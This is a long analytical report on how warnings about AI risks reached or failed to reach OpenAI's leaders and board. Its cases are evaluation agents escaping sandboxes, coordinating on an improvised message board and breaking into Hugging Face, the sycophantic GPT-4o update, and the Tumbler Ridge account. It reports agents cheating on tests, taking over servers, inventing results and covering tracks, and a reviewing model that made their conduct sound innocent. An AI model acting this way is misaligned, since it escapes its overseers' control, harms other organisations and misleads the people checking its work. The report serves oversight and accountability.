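Regulators may learn more than the public. California's attorney general is investigating the Hugging Face incident, and on 14 October the Federal Trade Commission demanded documents from OpenAI about its safety incidents and safeguards, according to *OpenAI Report Card*. If those documents include the committee's papers, regulators can compare what managers told the directors with what OpenAI's staff knew.

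## The 2026 agent break-ins: warnings that were seen but not passed up

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is an AI system that works on a task by itself over many steps, running programs and using other software. Nobody at OpenAI had told these agents to attack another company, and OpenAI didn't discover the attack until a week after it ended. But more than six weeks before the attack began, some OpenAI staff had seen agents reach the internet without permission.

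OpenAI has since published an account, with dates, of what its staff noticed, so outsiders can see how far most of the warnings got.

### How isolated agents came to cooperate

OpenAI runs its tests in sandboxes, virtual computers meant to keep a model's actions from affecting the outside world. The agents sometimes needed to install software, so OpenAI gave them access to an internal server that stored software packages. Agents working on separate tasks used the same server and often the same login.

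According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, on 12 May an agent left a note on the server asking other agents for a missing file it needed. The next day, other agents found notes like this and added their own. The server became a message board for agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart. By 26 May, some agents had also found a way to reach the internet through the server.

Much of this happened during training. OpenAI later searched the written reasoning from one training run and found that unauthorised messages and attempts to probe the surrounding systems had become more common as the run went on. That run contributed to a research prototype that OpenAI never planned to release. Agents using this prototype carried out most of the July attack, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary of the technical report.

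In July, OpenAI was testing the prototype and another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking exercises. In each exercise, an agent must exploit a flaw in a piece of software and retrieve some data, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI ran the models without some of the safeguards used in its public products to measure their full ability. Its models had never solved 198 of the exercises, and some were impossible. Agents stuck on these looked for ways to cheat, and 93% of the exercises they discussed on the message board were among the 198.

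Two members of METR, a nonprofit that assesses risks from advanced AI, and one of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, investigated why the cheating spread to another company. They report in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the agents could soon produce a flag for any exercise, but wrongly believed that the automated scorer would check how they got it. The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked. About 1,200 agents used the main message board between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

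### Three warnings in six weeks

The agents first took confidential data from Hugging Face's servers on 11 July. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) says that OpenAI missed several warning signs or failed to act on them. The table shows what happened to the three that OpenAI's staff noticed before that date.

| Warning | Noticed | Reported | Understood | Acted on | Days before 11 July |
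|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and some disallowed internet access | Unclear, but the leaders who handled the July failure did not know about the board | No | Nothing that OpenAI has described | 46 |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged scanning of the internal network, and responders traced it to ExploitGym | To on-call staff | In part: responders identified the message board, but nobody grasped how serious it was | On-call staff advised that the evaluation need not stop | 14 |
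| 4–5 July | The package server failed, and responders found that agents had taken administrator control of it | To the leaders responsible for incident response | In part: they saw a security flaw | OpenAI rebuilt the server and resumed the evaluations on 7 July | 6 |

OpenAI's account of the May sighting is very short and does not identify the team or whom it told. The team may have thought it was seeing ordinary reward hacking, the term researchers use when AI models find unintended ways to score well on a task. This happens often, and OpenAI describes it as a common problem that it constantly works to fix. People who see agents cheat every week could easily treat a note on a server as one more trick. That would be similar to how NASA's engineers got used to damaged O-rings, but OpenAI has not published enough about the team to confirm this explanation.

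The responders in June understood much more. They worked out that agents in the ExploitGym evaluation were using the server as a message board and to reach other systems. The advice to let the evaluation continue has a reasonable defence, because a hacking test is supposed to produce hacking. But the exercises asked agents to attack specific software, which did not include the package server. Once responders knew that, they had evidence that the agents had left the test.

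The third warning went furthest up the company. Agents had used the server so heavily that it failed late on 4 July, and an alert the next day led responders to discover the takeover. They took the server offline, withdrew the agents' credentials and blocked the flaw the agents had used. OpenAI reported the flaw to the manufacturer. The security work was competent, but the leaders in charge did not know about the message board or see why communication between agents mattered, even though responders had identified the board eight days earlier.

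A leader who had known might have asked how agents on separate tasks had shared commands and passwords. The rebuild wiped the message board, but OpenAI had kept the old server's storage, so someone could still have read the messages. By 8 July, the day after the evaluations resumed, agents had regained internet access and set up a new message board on the rebuilt server.

This episode closely fits Turner's idea of a decoy, a well-defined problem that distracts people from a worse one. The software flaw had a clear cause, and the security team could fix it in two days. The agents' tendency to cooperate without permission had no clear cause or quick fix, and it continued after the flaw was fixed. OpenAI's list of dangers included hacking but did not help, because the tests measured how well a model could hack when asked and relied on the sandbox to keep the hacking inside the test.

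### Where the time went

OpenAI finally stopped the evaluation after another security alert on 19 July, 68 days after the first note on the server. The team's sighting in late May divides those days into two periods:

12 May to 26 May: 14 days before anyone is known to have noticed

26 May to 19 July: 54 days after the first sighting

54 ÷ 68 ≈ 0.79

Nearly four-fifths of the delay came after someone at OpenAI had seen the problem. OpenAI dates the sighting only to around 26 May, but even if it happened on 30 May, 50 days of the delay, or 74%, came afterwards.

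Better detection would have saved at most the first 14 days. The rest of the delay depended on how people responded to what they had seen. The last of the three warnings came six days before the agents took anything from Hugging Face. Stopping the evaluation on 5 July, and keeping it stopped until someone had explained the agents' communication, would probably have prevented this.

Staff did not notice the steady rise in bad behaviour during training until OpenAI searched old records after the attack. OpenAI already used software to monitor the reasoning in many of its training runs and most of its internal coding work, but not in the evaluations behind the attack. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate is slightly optimistic, because OpenAI improved the monitors using what it learned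 from the incident. The team in May could have given a much earlier warning.

### How OpenAI learned about Hugging Face

Hugging Face found the intrusion itself and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. The next day, OpenAI asked as a customer whether its own data was affected.

The alert on 19 July was about unusual activity on accounts connected to the package server. Agents had taken control of part of OpenAI's research network, in an attack separate from the one on Hugging Face. While investigating this, responders found Hugging Face passwords among files that agents had stored on an outside service. They contacted Hugging Face on 20 July and learned that it had already replaced two of those passwords because of its own breach. Hugging Face had also found the name of OpenAI's server during its investigation. OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July.

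The discovery therefore depended partly on luck. If the agents had left OpenAI's network alone, there would have been no alert on 19 July, and OpenAI might have first heard about the attack from the victim, Hugging Face. Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI by the time OpenAI made the connection, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

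The four days between Hugging Face's disclosure and the connection were a small part of the total, but they show how a risk model can shape what people look for. OpenAI's staff knew that agents in a hacking test had recently escaped onto an internal server. When they then read that an AI agent had broken into Hugging Face, which hosts test data, they treated OpenAI as a possible victim. In *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, Forlini (2026) concluded that OpenAI's monitoring was inadequate and had failed to alert the researchers running the evaluation.

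### Could or should

OpenAI published its technical report and a shorter summary on 26 August, and accepted more blame in the summary. In the technical report, it wrote that with hindsight some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while in the summary it wrote that they "should have". It also admitted in the summary that weaknesses in how it responded to and escalated early warnings contributed to the incident.

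The difference between "could" and "should" may just be careless editing, but the two words suggest different remedies. Saying the signals could have led to a faster response implies that the company was unlucky and needs more sensitive alarms, while saying they should have implies that people had enough information to act and the company needs to find out why they did not. The June warning supports "should", because the responders correctly identified the message board while the evaluation was still running, without the benefit of hindsight.

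Outsiders do not know how many similar alerts turned out to be harmless. The on-call staff's advice on 27 June was an understandable mistake if they had dealt with 200 false alarms from hacking tests that month, but a poor decision if they had dealt with three. OpenAI could publish the number without helping attackers. The company is still reviewing how it responds when models misbehave in training and testing, and the technical report deals mainly with technical lessons.

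### The warnings that executives did receive

As far as outsiders can tell, the three warnings in the table stopped below OpenAI's top executives, but another seems to have reached them. On 29 September, the New York Times reported that two employees had emailed senior executives months before the attack, worried that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible for the models to come out on time. The employees said that no new security measures followed. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces the opening of the Times article.

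If that is right, the employees reported the problem to people who had the power to fix it and chose not to. The missing monitors they warned about were a large part of why the attack went unseen. The New York Times saw the messages, so the exchange is well supported. The claim that nothing followed comes from anonymous employees, and OpenAI may have made changes they did not know about. Marcus, a longtime critic of the AI industry, wants the company's management replaced, but the opening of one article is limited evidence for such a strong conclusion.

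OpenAI's board had heard about a different security problem. Since before ChatGPT's launch in late 2022, staff had complained to top leaders and directors that outsiders could easily get at the company's technology, according to five people familiar with the matter cited in The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*. Some of the staff came away thinking that management cared more about keeping up with competitors than about security. An OpenAI spokesperson said that the company invests heavily in security and that its recent actions show the programme is working.

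The people who made those complaints were worried about spies and thieves, and did not predict an attack by OpenAI's own agents. But one complaint was that too many people inside OpenAI could see too much, and the agents later exploited a widely shared login. A director who had asked how the company separated its internal systems might have learned something useful against both dangers.

### What the directors knew

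Much more is publicly known about the Safety and Security Committee's role after the attack than before it. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that it was regularly briefing the committee on the emergency restrictions the company had imposed. Three days later, a spokesperson said the company's review had "oversight from our Safety and Security Committee", as quoted in Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). OpenAI also promised to go through the completed review with the committee and the internal Safety Advisory Group. Directors were therefore involved within about a day of the company finding out about the attack.

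It is not known whether anyone told the directors about the sighting in May, the alert in June or the server failure in July. The leaders of the July response did not know about the message board, so they are unlikely to have told the directors about it. The directors may have learned that a server had failed and that staff had repaired it, which would have sounded like routine maintenance. An employee could also have contacted a director privately, as one did about GPT-4's early release in India, but no account of such contact has appeared.

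OpenAI never planned to release the prototype, so nobody needed to brief the committee on a launch. One of the models involved in the 19 July activity was closer to the committee's usual work, because it belonged to the same family as Astra, which was released less than seven weeks later. OpenAI stresses that this model's final stages of training, which shape much of a model's behaviour, differed from Astra's.

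The directors oversee the investigation, so they are well placed to find out why they heard so little. They can ask to see the original records from May and June, and ask who opened them and who decided they needed no further attention. They could then ask the same about other alerts that staff closed in those months. A summary from management would be less useful, since managers would have to describe a failure in their own reporting.

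In July, directors could also have asked whether anyone had seen similar behaviour before. A search of the previous fortnight's alerts would have turned up the responders' finding of 27 June.

### The outside investigation

OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine the agents' behaviour, and was generous in some ways. The three investigators spent six days at its offices over three visits and spoke to nine researchers in some depth. They took no payment but used roughly $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. The table compares what METR had said a thorough investigation would need, as The Decoder reports it, with what the investigators got.

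| What METR wants for a full investigation | What the investigators had |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved and reproduce the behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol, which played the smaller part; OpenAI had locked the main model away, including from its own researchers |
| Complete transcripts | About 1,300, covering a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the main message board from 7 to 13 July |
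| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data to see how the behaviour arose | Outside the agreed scope |
| A judgement on whether the planned fixes would work | Outside the agreed scope |

The investigators answered seven agreed questions, including which models took part, how the agents reasoned and whether they tried to hide their actions. OpenAI set the period as 26 June to 13 July, but nearly all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. The evaluations resumed on 7 July, so the detailed evidence began after all three warnings. OpenAI's own investigation process was out of scope, and the investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication. They could not check what OpenAI wrote about who knew what, so the only detailed account of how its staff handled the warnings comes from OpenAI.

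OpenAI could also remove any non-public information beyond the basic terms of the engagement. METR wrote that, except where noted in the report, these redactions left out nothing important to its conclusions. But it acknowledged that it depends on good relationships with AI companies, and that while drafting the report and negotiating redactions, it had worried about discouraging them from inviting outsiders in again. The NTSB did not have to worry about this with Boeing. METR stood by its findings, and its openness about the pressure makes them easier to trust.

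The volume of material caused another problem. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (the short chunks of text a model processes), so the investigators relied heavily on AI agents to read them. They mostly used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. They found that it sometimes adopted the point of view of the agents it was reviewing and made their behaviour sound more innocent than it was. The investigators checked what they could by hand, but could not rule out that the model had misled them.

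The process for correcting gaps in the evidence worked very well. The first two visits relied on about 285 transcripts, and METR wrote in its draft that these probably contained only a minority of the relevant activity. OpenAI repeated the analysis, estimated that they contained roughly 30%, and invited the investigators back to study a nearly complete set. Reviewers who can publish the limits of their evidence have some power to get better evidence, even without a legal right to demand documents.

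Members of Congress were less satisfied with what OpenAI had disclosed. Senator Josh Hawley called it "reckless" that OpenAI had not acted more drastically once researchers knew the agents had gone out of control, and he complained about redactions in the company's report, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Senator Richard Blumenthal asked about earlier containment failures and restrictions on the independent investigators, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI faces Senate probe over Hugging Face breach*. Representative Greg Casar wrote that OpenAI's reply to his questions was insufficient because the company had not released the logs he requested. Blumenthal's question about earlier failures is the most useful for understanding the board's position because it covers the period that METR and Redwood did not examine.

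Outside investigators also need employees who are willing to talk to them. Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, two of whom had helped investigate the attack. One of them, Mikita Balesni, wrote that OpenAI had told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He feared that the company would use the dismissals as an excuse to end its work with METR. OpenAI replied that all three had broken its rules on sensitive information and it remained committed to outside evaluation, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

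Balesni's fear about METR seems not to have come true, since OpenAI included METR among the outside assessors it announced in November. The dismissals could still make other employees more careful about what they tell METR, even if OpenAI's reasons were sound.

### New rules for escalation

OpenAI concluded that the agents' behaviour did not fit neatly into its existing categories of safety and security incidents. It is now writing a protocol that lists the kinds of behaviour staff must escalate, with a response for each level of severity. The list includes attempts to get around a boundary, unauthorised coordination between agents and attacks on other organisations' security. The protocol will also specify which teams must take part and who can stop an evaluation, isolate a system or approve a restart.

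These rules would have made a large difference to all three warnings. In May, the team saw agents coordinating and reaching the internet, and it would now have to report both. In June, the responders would have had to involve specialists in model behaviour as well as security. In July, a named person would have had to approve the restart and would have had good reason to ask why the agents had attacked the server.

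Companies naturally write rules that would have prevented their last accident, but those rules are less reliable for preventing the next one. Suppose an agent gives researchers false results so that they keep a favourable test, but doesn't contact any other agent or cross any network boundary. An employee who noticed something odd about the results might find no matching trigger for reporting it. OpenAI plans alignment audits, which review how models behave, to look for problems that its existing tests would miss. It could also add a rule that staff should report any behaviour they can't explain in a system with access to the outside world, even if it matches nothing on the list of triggers.

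OpenAI's description of the protocol also doesn't specify when the directors must be told about an incident. Its report mentions the Safety and Security Committee only in a general account of who oversees safety. A sensible minimum would be to tell the committee's chair within a day whenever agents take control of an internal system or reach the internet without permission. Such events should be rare enough for a part-time director to read about each one, and if they aren't, the directors should know that.

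The right to stop an evaluation also depends on working equipment. David Robinson, who led OpenAI's safety transparency work before leaving the company, has described a later incident in which a "kill switch" failed to stop an agent. In an essay summarised by Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company's safety culture is broken*, he argues that OpenAI fixes problems only after they appear, and that AI developers should learn from nuclear engineering and aviation. The switch illustrates his point, because engineers in those fields routinely test emergency shutdowns before they need them. Directors can ask for the date and result of the last test without understanding how the switch works.

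### Anthropic, Google and Meta

Agents from developers other than OpenAI also escaped from tests. In May 2026, METR published its *Frontier Risk Report*, which covers AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. All four gave METR access to their most capable internal models and much private information. The Decoder reports that METR documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, including escaping from sandboxes, inventing results and trying to cover their tracks. Anthropic had separately reported that its agents escaped from sandboxes to cheat on tasks.

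The report is dated 19 May, about a week before the team at OpenAI saw an agent using the message board. All four companies therefore knew that an agent could escape from a sandbox, and METR had described such escapes in public with OpenAI's cooperation. Staff at OpenAI still did not treat what they saw as serious, perhaps because the people who dealt with METR were not those watching the evaluations. In August, METR noted reports that other companies' agents had also improvised message boards.

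METR's report is public, so directors at all four companies could have read it without their managers passing it on. But a director at Alphabet or Meta would have had to recognise that it was relevant to her committee. Alphabet's Audit and Compliance Committee oversees major risks, including data security, and Meta's Audit and Risk Oversight Committee has a similar job that includes cybersecurity. Both committees also supervise their company's accounts, so they have to divide their time between financial reporting and problems such as an agent escaping from a test. Google DeepMind's AGI Futures Council, which includes some Alphabet directors, looks like a better place to discuss such escapes.

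The Decoder's account does not mention whether managers told any of these bodies about the incidents. Directors at Alphabet and Meta could ask METR for as much detail as confidentiality allows about the incidents that involved their own company, then check whether the papers they received that spring covered them. If the papers mention none of the incidents, the directors can ask who decided to leave them out.

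## Two staff warnings that did not meet the company's criteria: GPT-4o and the Tumbler Ridge account

The team that saw OpenAI's agents using a message board in May 2026 may not have told anyone senior. In two cases a year earlier, people at OpenAI did raise concerns, and colleagues considered them, but the company's criteria gave little basis for acting on them. One concern was about a ChatGPT update that some testers thought felt slightly off. The other was about a user who, eight months later, killed eight people, two at her home and six at a school, in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia.

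### A model that learned to please

A sycophantic chatbot tries to please the user even when this makes its answers less accurate or useful. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* mentions flattery and excessive agreement as typical signs. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts that when one user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations, ChatGPT supplied slogans praising hunger.

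The fault came from reinforcement learning, during which OpenAI scores a model's answers with several reward signals for qualities such as correctness, safety and helpfulness. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. A thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but people also tend to approve of answers that agree with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that this signal and several other changes, which had each looked beneficial when tested alone, together weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

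Before the launch, OpenAI put the update through four kinds of check.

| Check | What it measured | Result for this update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Maths, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness, on prepared sets of questions | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly direct harm by malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health | No problem that OpenAI has reported |
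| A/B test | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns among a small number of users | Users seemed to like it |
| Hands-on testing by experts on the staff | How the model felt in conversation | Some disliked its tone and style, and some said it felt slightly off |

In an A/B test, a company gives some users the new version and compares their reactions with those of users on the old one. The test was a poor check on the April update because it counted thumbs-up clicks, which OpenAI had just trained the model to earn. The users most at risk may have clicked thumbs-up too, since people in a bad state can enjoy being told they are right.

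None of the launch evaluations tracked sycophancy, although OpenAI's Model Spec, a published description of how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged it, and staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for some time. Researchers at the company were also studying emotional reliance on chatbots, but OpenAI had no test for either problem that could stop a launch. The testers' remarks were the only evidence against the update, and no tester had named sycophancy as the problem.

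OpenAI launched the update because the test results were good, and later called this "the wrong call". The decision was understandable. People who work with a model every day may dislike any change to its personality, and a manager would have had trouble defending a choice to override a successful user test because of a feeling. But before deciding, OpenAI could have asked the uneasy testers for the conversations that bothered them and spent a day or two trying similar ones.

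### A weekend in use

OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. Users complained that ChatGPT had become absurdly flattering, and by Sunday staff monitoring user feedback and other early signs agreed that something was wrong. That night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation. On Monday they began to restore the previous version, which took about a day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

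The people in the A/B test were also ordinary users, but they had raised no alarm. One likely reason is that OpenAI reduced their reactions to totals. After the launch, users could describe and share particular conversations, and a single reply praising hunger is more informative than a small rise in the approval rate. OpenAI also admitted that it had given little attention to how many people had begun asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice.

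The company then promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour, including deception, unreliability and personality, as grounds for blocking a launch, even if the only evidence was qualitative and the A/B test results were good. It also began adding sycophancy tests to its launch process, planned to let volunteers try some models early, and said it would announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations.

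The rule about qualitative evidence is the most valuable of these for finding risks that nobody has listed, because a tester's unease can count against a model whatever its cause, while a sycophancy test detects only sycophancy. But OpenAI did not specify who would decide how much unease is enough, and a manager with a deadline and a good A/B result will be tempted to require a lot.

### What OpenAI knew about the account

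In June 2025, OpenAI's automated systems flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar. Staff reviewed her conversations and banned the account for misuse in "furtherance of violent activities". OpenAI considered telling the police but decided the case did not meet its threshold of "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others". The company confirmed all this after the Tumbler Ridge shooting, according to CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence* (2026).

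On 10 February 2026, Van Rootselaar, who was 18, killed her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at home. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, wounded about two dozen other people and shot herself. OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) after the attack. It also found that she had opened another account after the ban and kept using ChatGPT.

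Financial Express' *The chatbot killer* summarises a Wall Street Journal report that revealed the debate inside OpenAI, citing anonymous sources. About a dozen employees looked at messages in which Van Rootselaar had described scenes of gun violence over several days. Some thought the threat might be real and wanted to inform the Canadian authorities, while others doubted that the case met the standard for doing so.

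Summaries of the same article differ on who settled the argument. Financial Express attributes the decision to the company's leaders, but Fortune (2026) attributes it to the dozen employees themselves. If Fortune is right, one side of a staff disagreement prevailed, but if Financial Express is right, some employees may have recommended a report to the police and been overruled by the leaders.

The victims' lawyers argue that leaders overruled the staff. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) describes complaints alleging that OpenAI's investigations team found a credible threat to real people and recommended telling the RCMP. The complaints filed in September 2026 add that Chris Lehane, the head of global affairs, or someone who worked under him overruled the team, and that Altman ratified the decision. The lawyers make this claim "on information and belief",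 meaning they believe it but lack first-hand knowledge of it.

Jason Kwon, by then OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane had any part in the decision. He said the investigators and the legal department report to him, and denied that public relations played a role. The statements Bond quotes do not identify who made the decision or address whether the investigators had recommended a referral.

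British Columbia's government has also sued OpenAI, and it too claims that Altman and other leaders overruled safety staff. The lawsuit adds little independent support for this claim, because Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026), relaying a Guardian report, traces the claim to the people who spoke to the Journal. OpenAI admits it considered a referral, so it is very likely that somebody there argued for one. How many people did so, and who turned them down, is still disputed.

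No court has tested these claims. By November there were 41 lawsuits, and OpenAI had asked a federal judge in California to dismiss them. According to Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026), OpenAI argued that it had no duty to warn the police because neither the company nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist. OpenAI also told the court that none of more than 10,000 messages mentioned the school. But its figures on how often Van Rootselaar used ChatGPT cover a period extending well past the June ban, so the messages probably include many that no reviewer had seen when OpenAI made its decision.

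*Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed weapons* (Joveski, 2026) relays a claim that ChatGPT advised Van Rootselaar on weapon accessories and joined in violent fantasies in the months before the attack. If true, this reflects terribly on the product, but it does not show what staff had read by June 2025.

The judge is due on 17 December to hear a request from the Journal's publisher to unseal the records. British Columbia's privacy commissioner is also investigating, and ordered OpenAI in September to hand over documents. OpenAI is challenging that order in court, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026). The commissioner's investigation covers the use of personal information and whether ChatGPT's replies could influence behaviour, so it may not establish who made the decision.

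### An attack that was not imminent

The reviewers who opposed a referral may have applied OpenAI's threshold correctly. The attack came eight months after the review, which is hard to call imminent, and the company says that Van Rootselaar never named the school. But a person can be dangerous for a long time before choosing a date or a target, and the rule gave staff no good way to act on that danger.

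The ban closed Van Rootselaar's account without alerting anyone who could visit her, and it would have left OpenAI unable to see what she was planning. She got around the ban with a new account, which OpenAI did not notice until after the shooting.

On 26 February 2026, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, Ann O'Leary, wrote to Canada's minister for AI, Evan Solomon. According to BetaKit's *Evan Solomon will meet Sam Altman as OpenAI faces pressure*, she wrote that OpenAI had refined its criteria over several months with experts in mental health, behaviour and policing. Mental health and behavioural specialists now helped with difficult cases, and reviewers took more account of the fact that a dangerous user might not discuss the target, means or timing of an attack. OpenAI would also set up a direct contact for Canadian police and get better at spotting banned users who came back. The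 Logic quotes O'Leary as writing that under the new rules "we would refer the account banned in June 2025".

This admission concerns the same account and much the same evidence, which suggests that the employees who wanted to call the police were asking for what soon became company policy. However, O'Leary wrote after the attack, when any company would have wanted to say this, and outsiders cannot check it by applying the new procedure to the old case.

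The published wording has changed little. In 2025, OpenAI said that it "may refer" a case to the police if reviewers found an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others. In April 2026, it said that it notifies the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". The newer wording is firmer and no longer limits the harm to serious physical harm, but it still requires the risk to be imminent. Most of the change must therefore be in how reviewers interpret "imminent".

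Solomon asked OpenAI to reassess every message it had flagged in the past year, according to Osman (2026) in *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*. The results would show how many other users met the new criteria but not the old ones. Engadget's *Canadian government says OpenAI will take further steps to strengthen safety protocols* (2026) reported that it was unclear whether Altman had agreed.

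### The price of a lower threshold

OpenAI set a high threshold for reporting users to the police because, it argues, reports raise privacy concerns and an unannounced police visit can be distressing. Many people who write about violence are writing fiction, expressing anger or describing thoughts that frighten them. Some of them might stop confiding in anyone if they expected a chatbot company to call the police.

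A report to police might not have saved anyone in Tumbler Ridge either. Officers had already visited the home several times over mental health concerns and had once removed guns. A report from OpenAI might have prompted another visit, or police might only have filed it. Mother Jones (2026) quotes a threat assessment specialist who similarly cautioned that a shooter's motives are usually complex and that single cases do not prove the technology caused the violence.

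False alarms are the biggest difficulty, and some invented numbers show why. Suppose that OpenAI's reviewers read 10,000 accounts a year because of violent conversations, and that ten of those users will go on to attack someone. Under a high threshold, reviewers report 20% of the future attackers and 0.5% of everyone else:

0.2 × 10 = 2 attackers

0.005 × 9,990 ≈ 50 false alarms

Under a low threshold, they report 80% of the attackers and 10% of everyone else:

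0.8 × 10 = 8 attackers

0.1 × 9,990 = 999 false alarms

With the lower threshold, reviewers report six more attackers to the police but also raise 949 more false alarms, or about 158 for each extra attacker. Only one report in 126 would be about a real attacker, compared with one in 26 at the higher threshold. Most reports are false alarms even though the reviewers in this example are eight times as likely to report an attacker as a harmless user, because harmless users outnumber attackers by 999 to one.

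If police could stop half of the attacks they heard about, those 949 extra visits would prevent three attacks. Many people would think that worthwhile, particularly if each attack would have killed several children. But some of the visits would go badly, and officers who had made a hundred pointless visits might not take the next one very seriously.

Adding a step may be better than choosing between the two thresholds. Suppose reviewers use the low threshold but send their 1,007 cases to specialists, who pass on 75% of the attackers and 10% of the others. The police then receive reports on six attackers and about 100 false alarms.

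| Policy | Attackers reported, out of 10 | False alarms | Reports for each attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| High threshold | 2 | 50 | 26 |
| Low threshold | 8 | 999 | 126 |
| Low threshold, then specialists | 6 | 100 | 18 |

Compared with the high threshold, this triples the number of attackers reported and only doubles the false alarms. OpenAI's use of behavioural experts since the June decision looks like a version of this approach. The gain depends on the specialists noticing things that the reviewers cannot. If the specialists apply the same rule to the same messages, they will mostly repeat the reviewers' mistakes.

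Testers' hunches about a new model are probably wrong most of the time too, but those false alarms do little harm. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. Holding each one for three days to investigate testers' complaints would have added 15 days of delay in total, and the company could still have released every update afterwards. A visit from the police cannot be undone in the same way. It therefore makes sense to require much less evidence for delaying a launch than for reporting a user.

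The remedies differ as well. With GPT-4o, the metrics did not measure the harm, so OpenAI needed a better test and permission to stop a launch even without such a test. With the Tumbler Ridge account, the automated system worked and staff recognised the danger of violence, so more testing would have achieved little. Someone had to decide how serious and imminent a danger must be to justify calling the police.

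### Whether any director heard

OpenAI's two post-mortems on GPT-4o do not mention the board or its Safety and Security Committee, and neither do the accounts of the June 2025 decision in Bond and Claims Journal (2026). The directors may still have heard about either case privately.

The directors may well not have known about either case. The committee's main briefings cover major launches, and OpenAI thought the April update to GPT-4o so minor that it did not announce it in advance. The decision about Van Rootselaar concerned one account among hundreds of millions and probably looked like routine enforcement of the usage rules. If Altman ratified that decision, as the lawsuits allege, one director did know about it in June 2025, but he was the chief executive whom the others were supposed to oversee.

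Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told Bond that the only people looking at the safety systems are those "who make money from it". He wants the law to require companies to report violent threats. In the meantime, an independent committee could provide a partial check, though part-time directors shouldn't rule on individual users or read thousands of violent conversations.

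Directors can decide the threshold for reporting an account to the police, because weighing lives against privacy takes no technical skill. To judge well, they would need to know how many accounts were reviewed, how many were reported and what the police found. They could also ask for a list of every case in which a reviewer recommended a report and the company declined. The Tumbler Ridge account, which had divided a dozen employees, would have stood out on that list. For each new model, they could ask to see the testers' unedited comments next to the A/B results.

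## Anthropic's trust, its risk reports and independent reviewers

Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI's safety committee in September 2026, was one of the first five members of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023. The trust is an outside body that now elects most of Anthropic's directors. Anthropic has also allowed outsiders to check its written case that its models are safe, and to publish their objections. These reviews could help the directors learn things that managers have missed.

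### How the trust chooses directors

In most companies, only stockholders can elect, remove or sue directors. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors can weigh the public's interests against profit, but the company worried that they would have little incentive to do so if they answered only to stockholders. In 2023 it created a special class of stock and gave it to a trust whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic. The stock is worth almost nothing as an investment, but it lets the trustees elect and remove a set number of directors.

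In *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Morley, Berger and Simmerman, three lawyers who helped to draft the arrangement, explain that the trustees would choose one of five directors at first and eventually three, as time passed or the company raised more money. Anthropic confirmed that directors chosen by the trust had become a majority of the board when it announced the appointment of Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. Press reports date the announcement to 14 April 2026.

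The board then had seven members, so four made a majority. The trust had earlier picked Jay Kreps and Reed Hastings, so its other choice was almost certainly Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The remaining three were Yasmin Razavi, chief executive Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela Amodei, the company's president.

Anthropic picked the first trustees after a year-long search. The trustees now choose their successors for one-year terms, in consultation with the company. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who has worked in global health, still chairs the trust. Kanika Bahl and Zach Robinson left in January 2026, when Anthropic (2026) announced the appointment of Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's supreme court. Another appointee, Richard Fontaine, runs a national security think tank, according to Anthropic.

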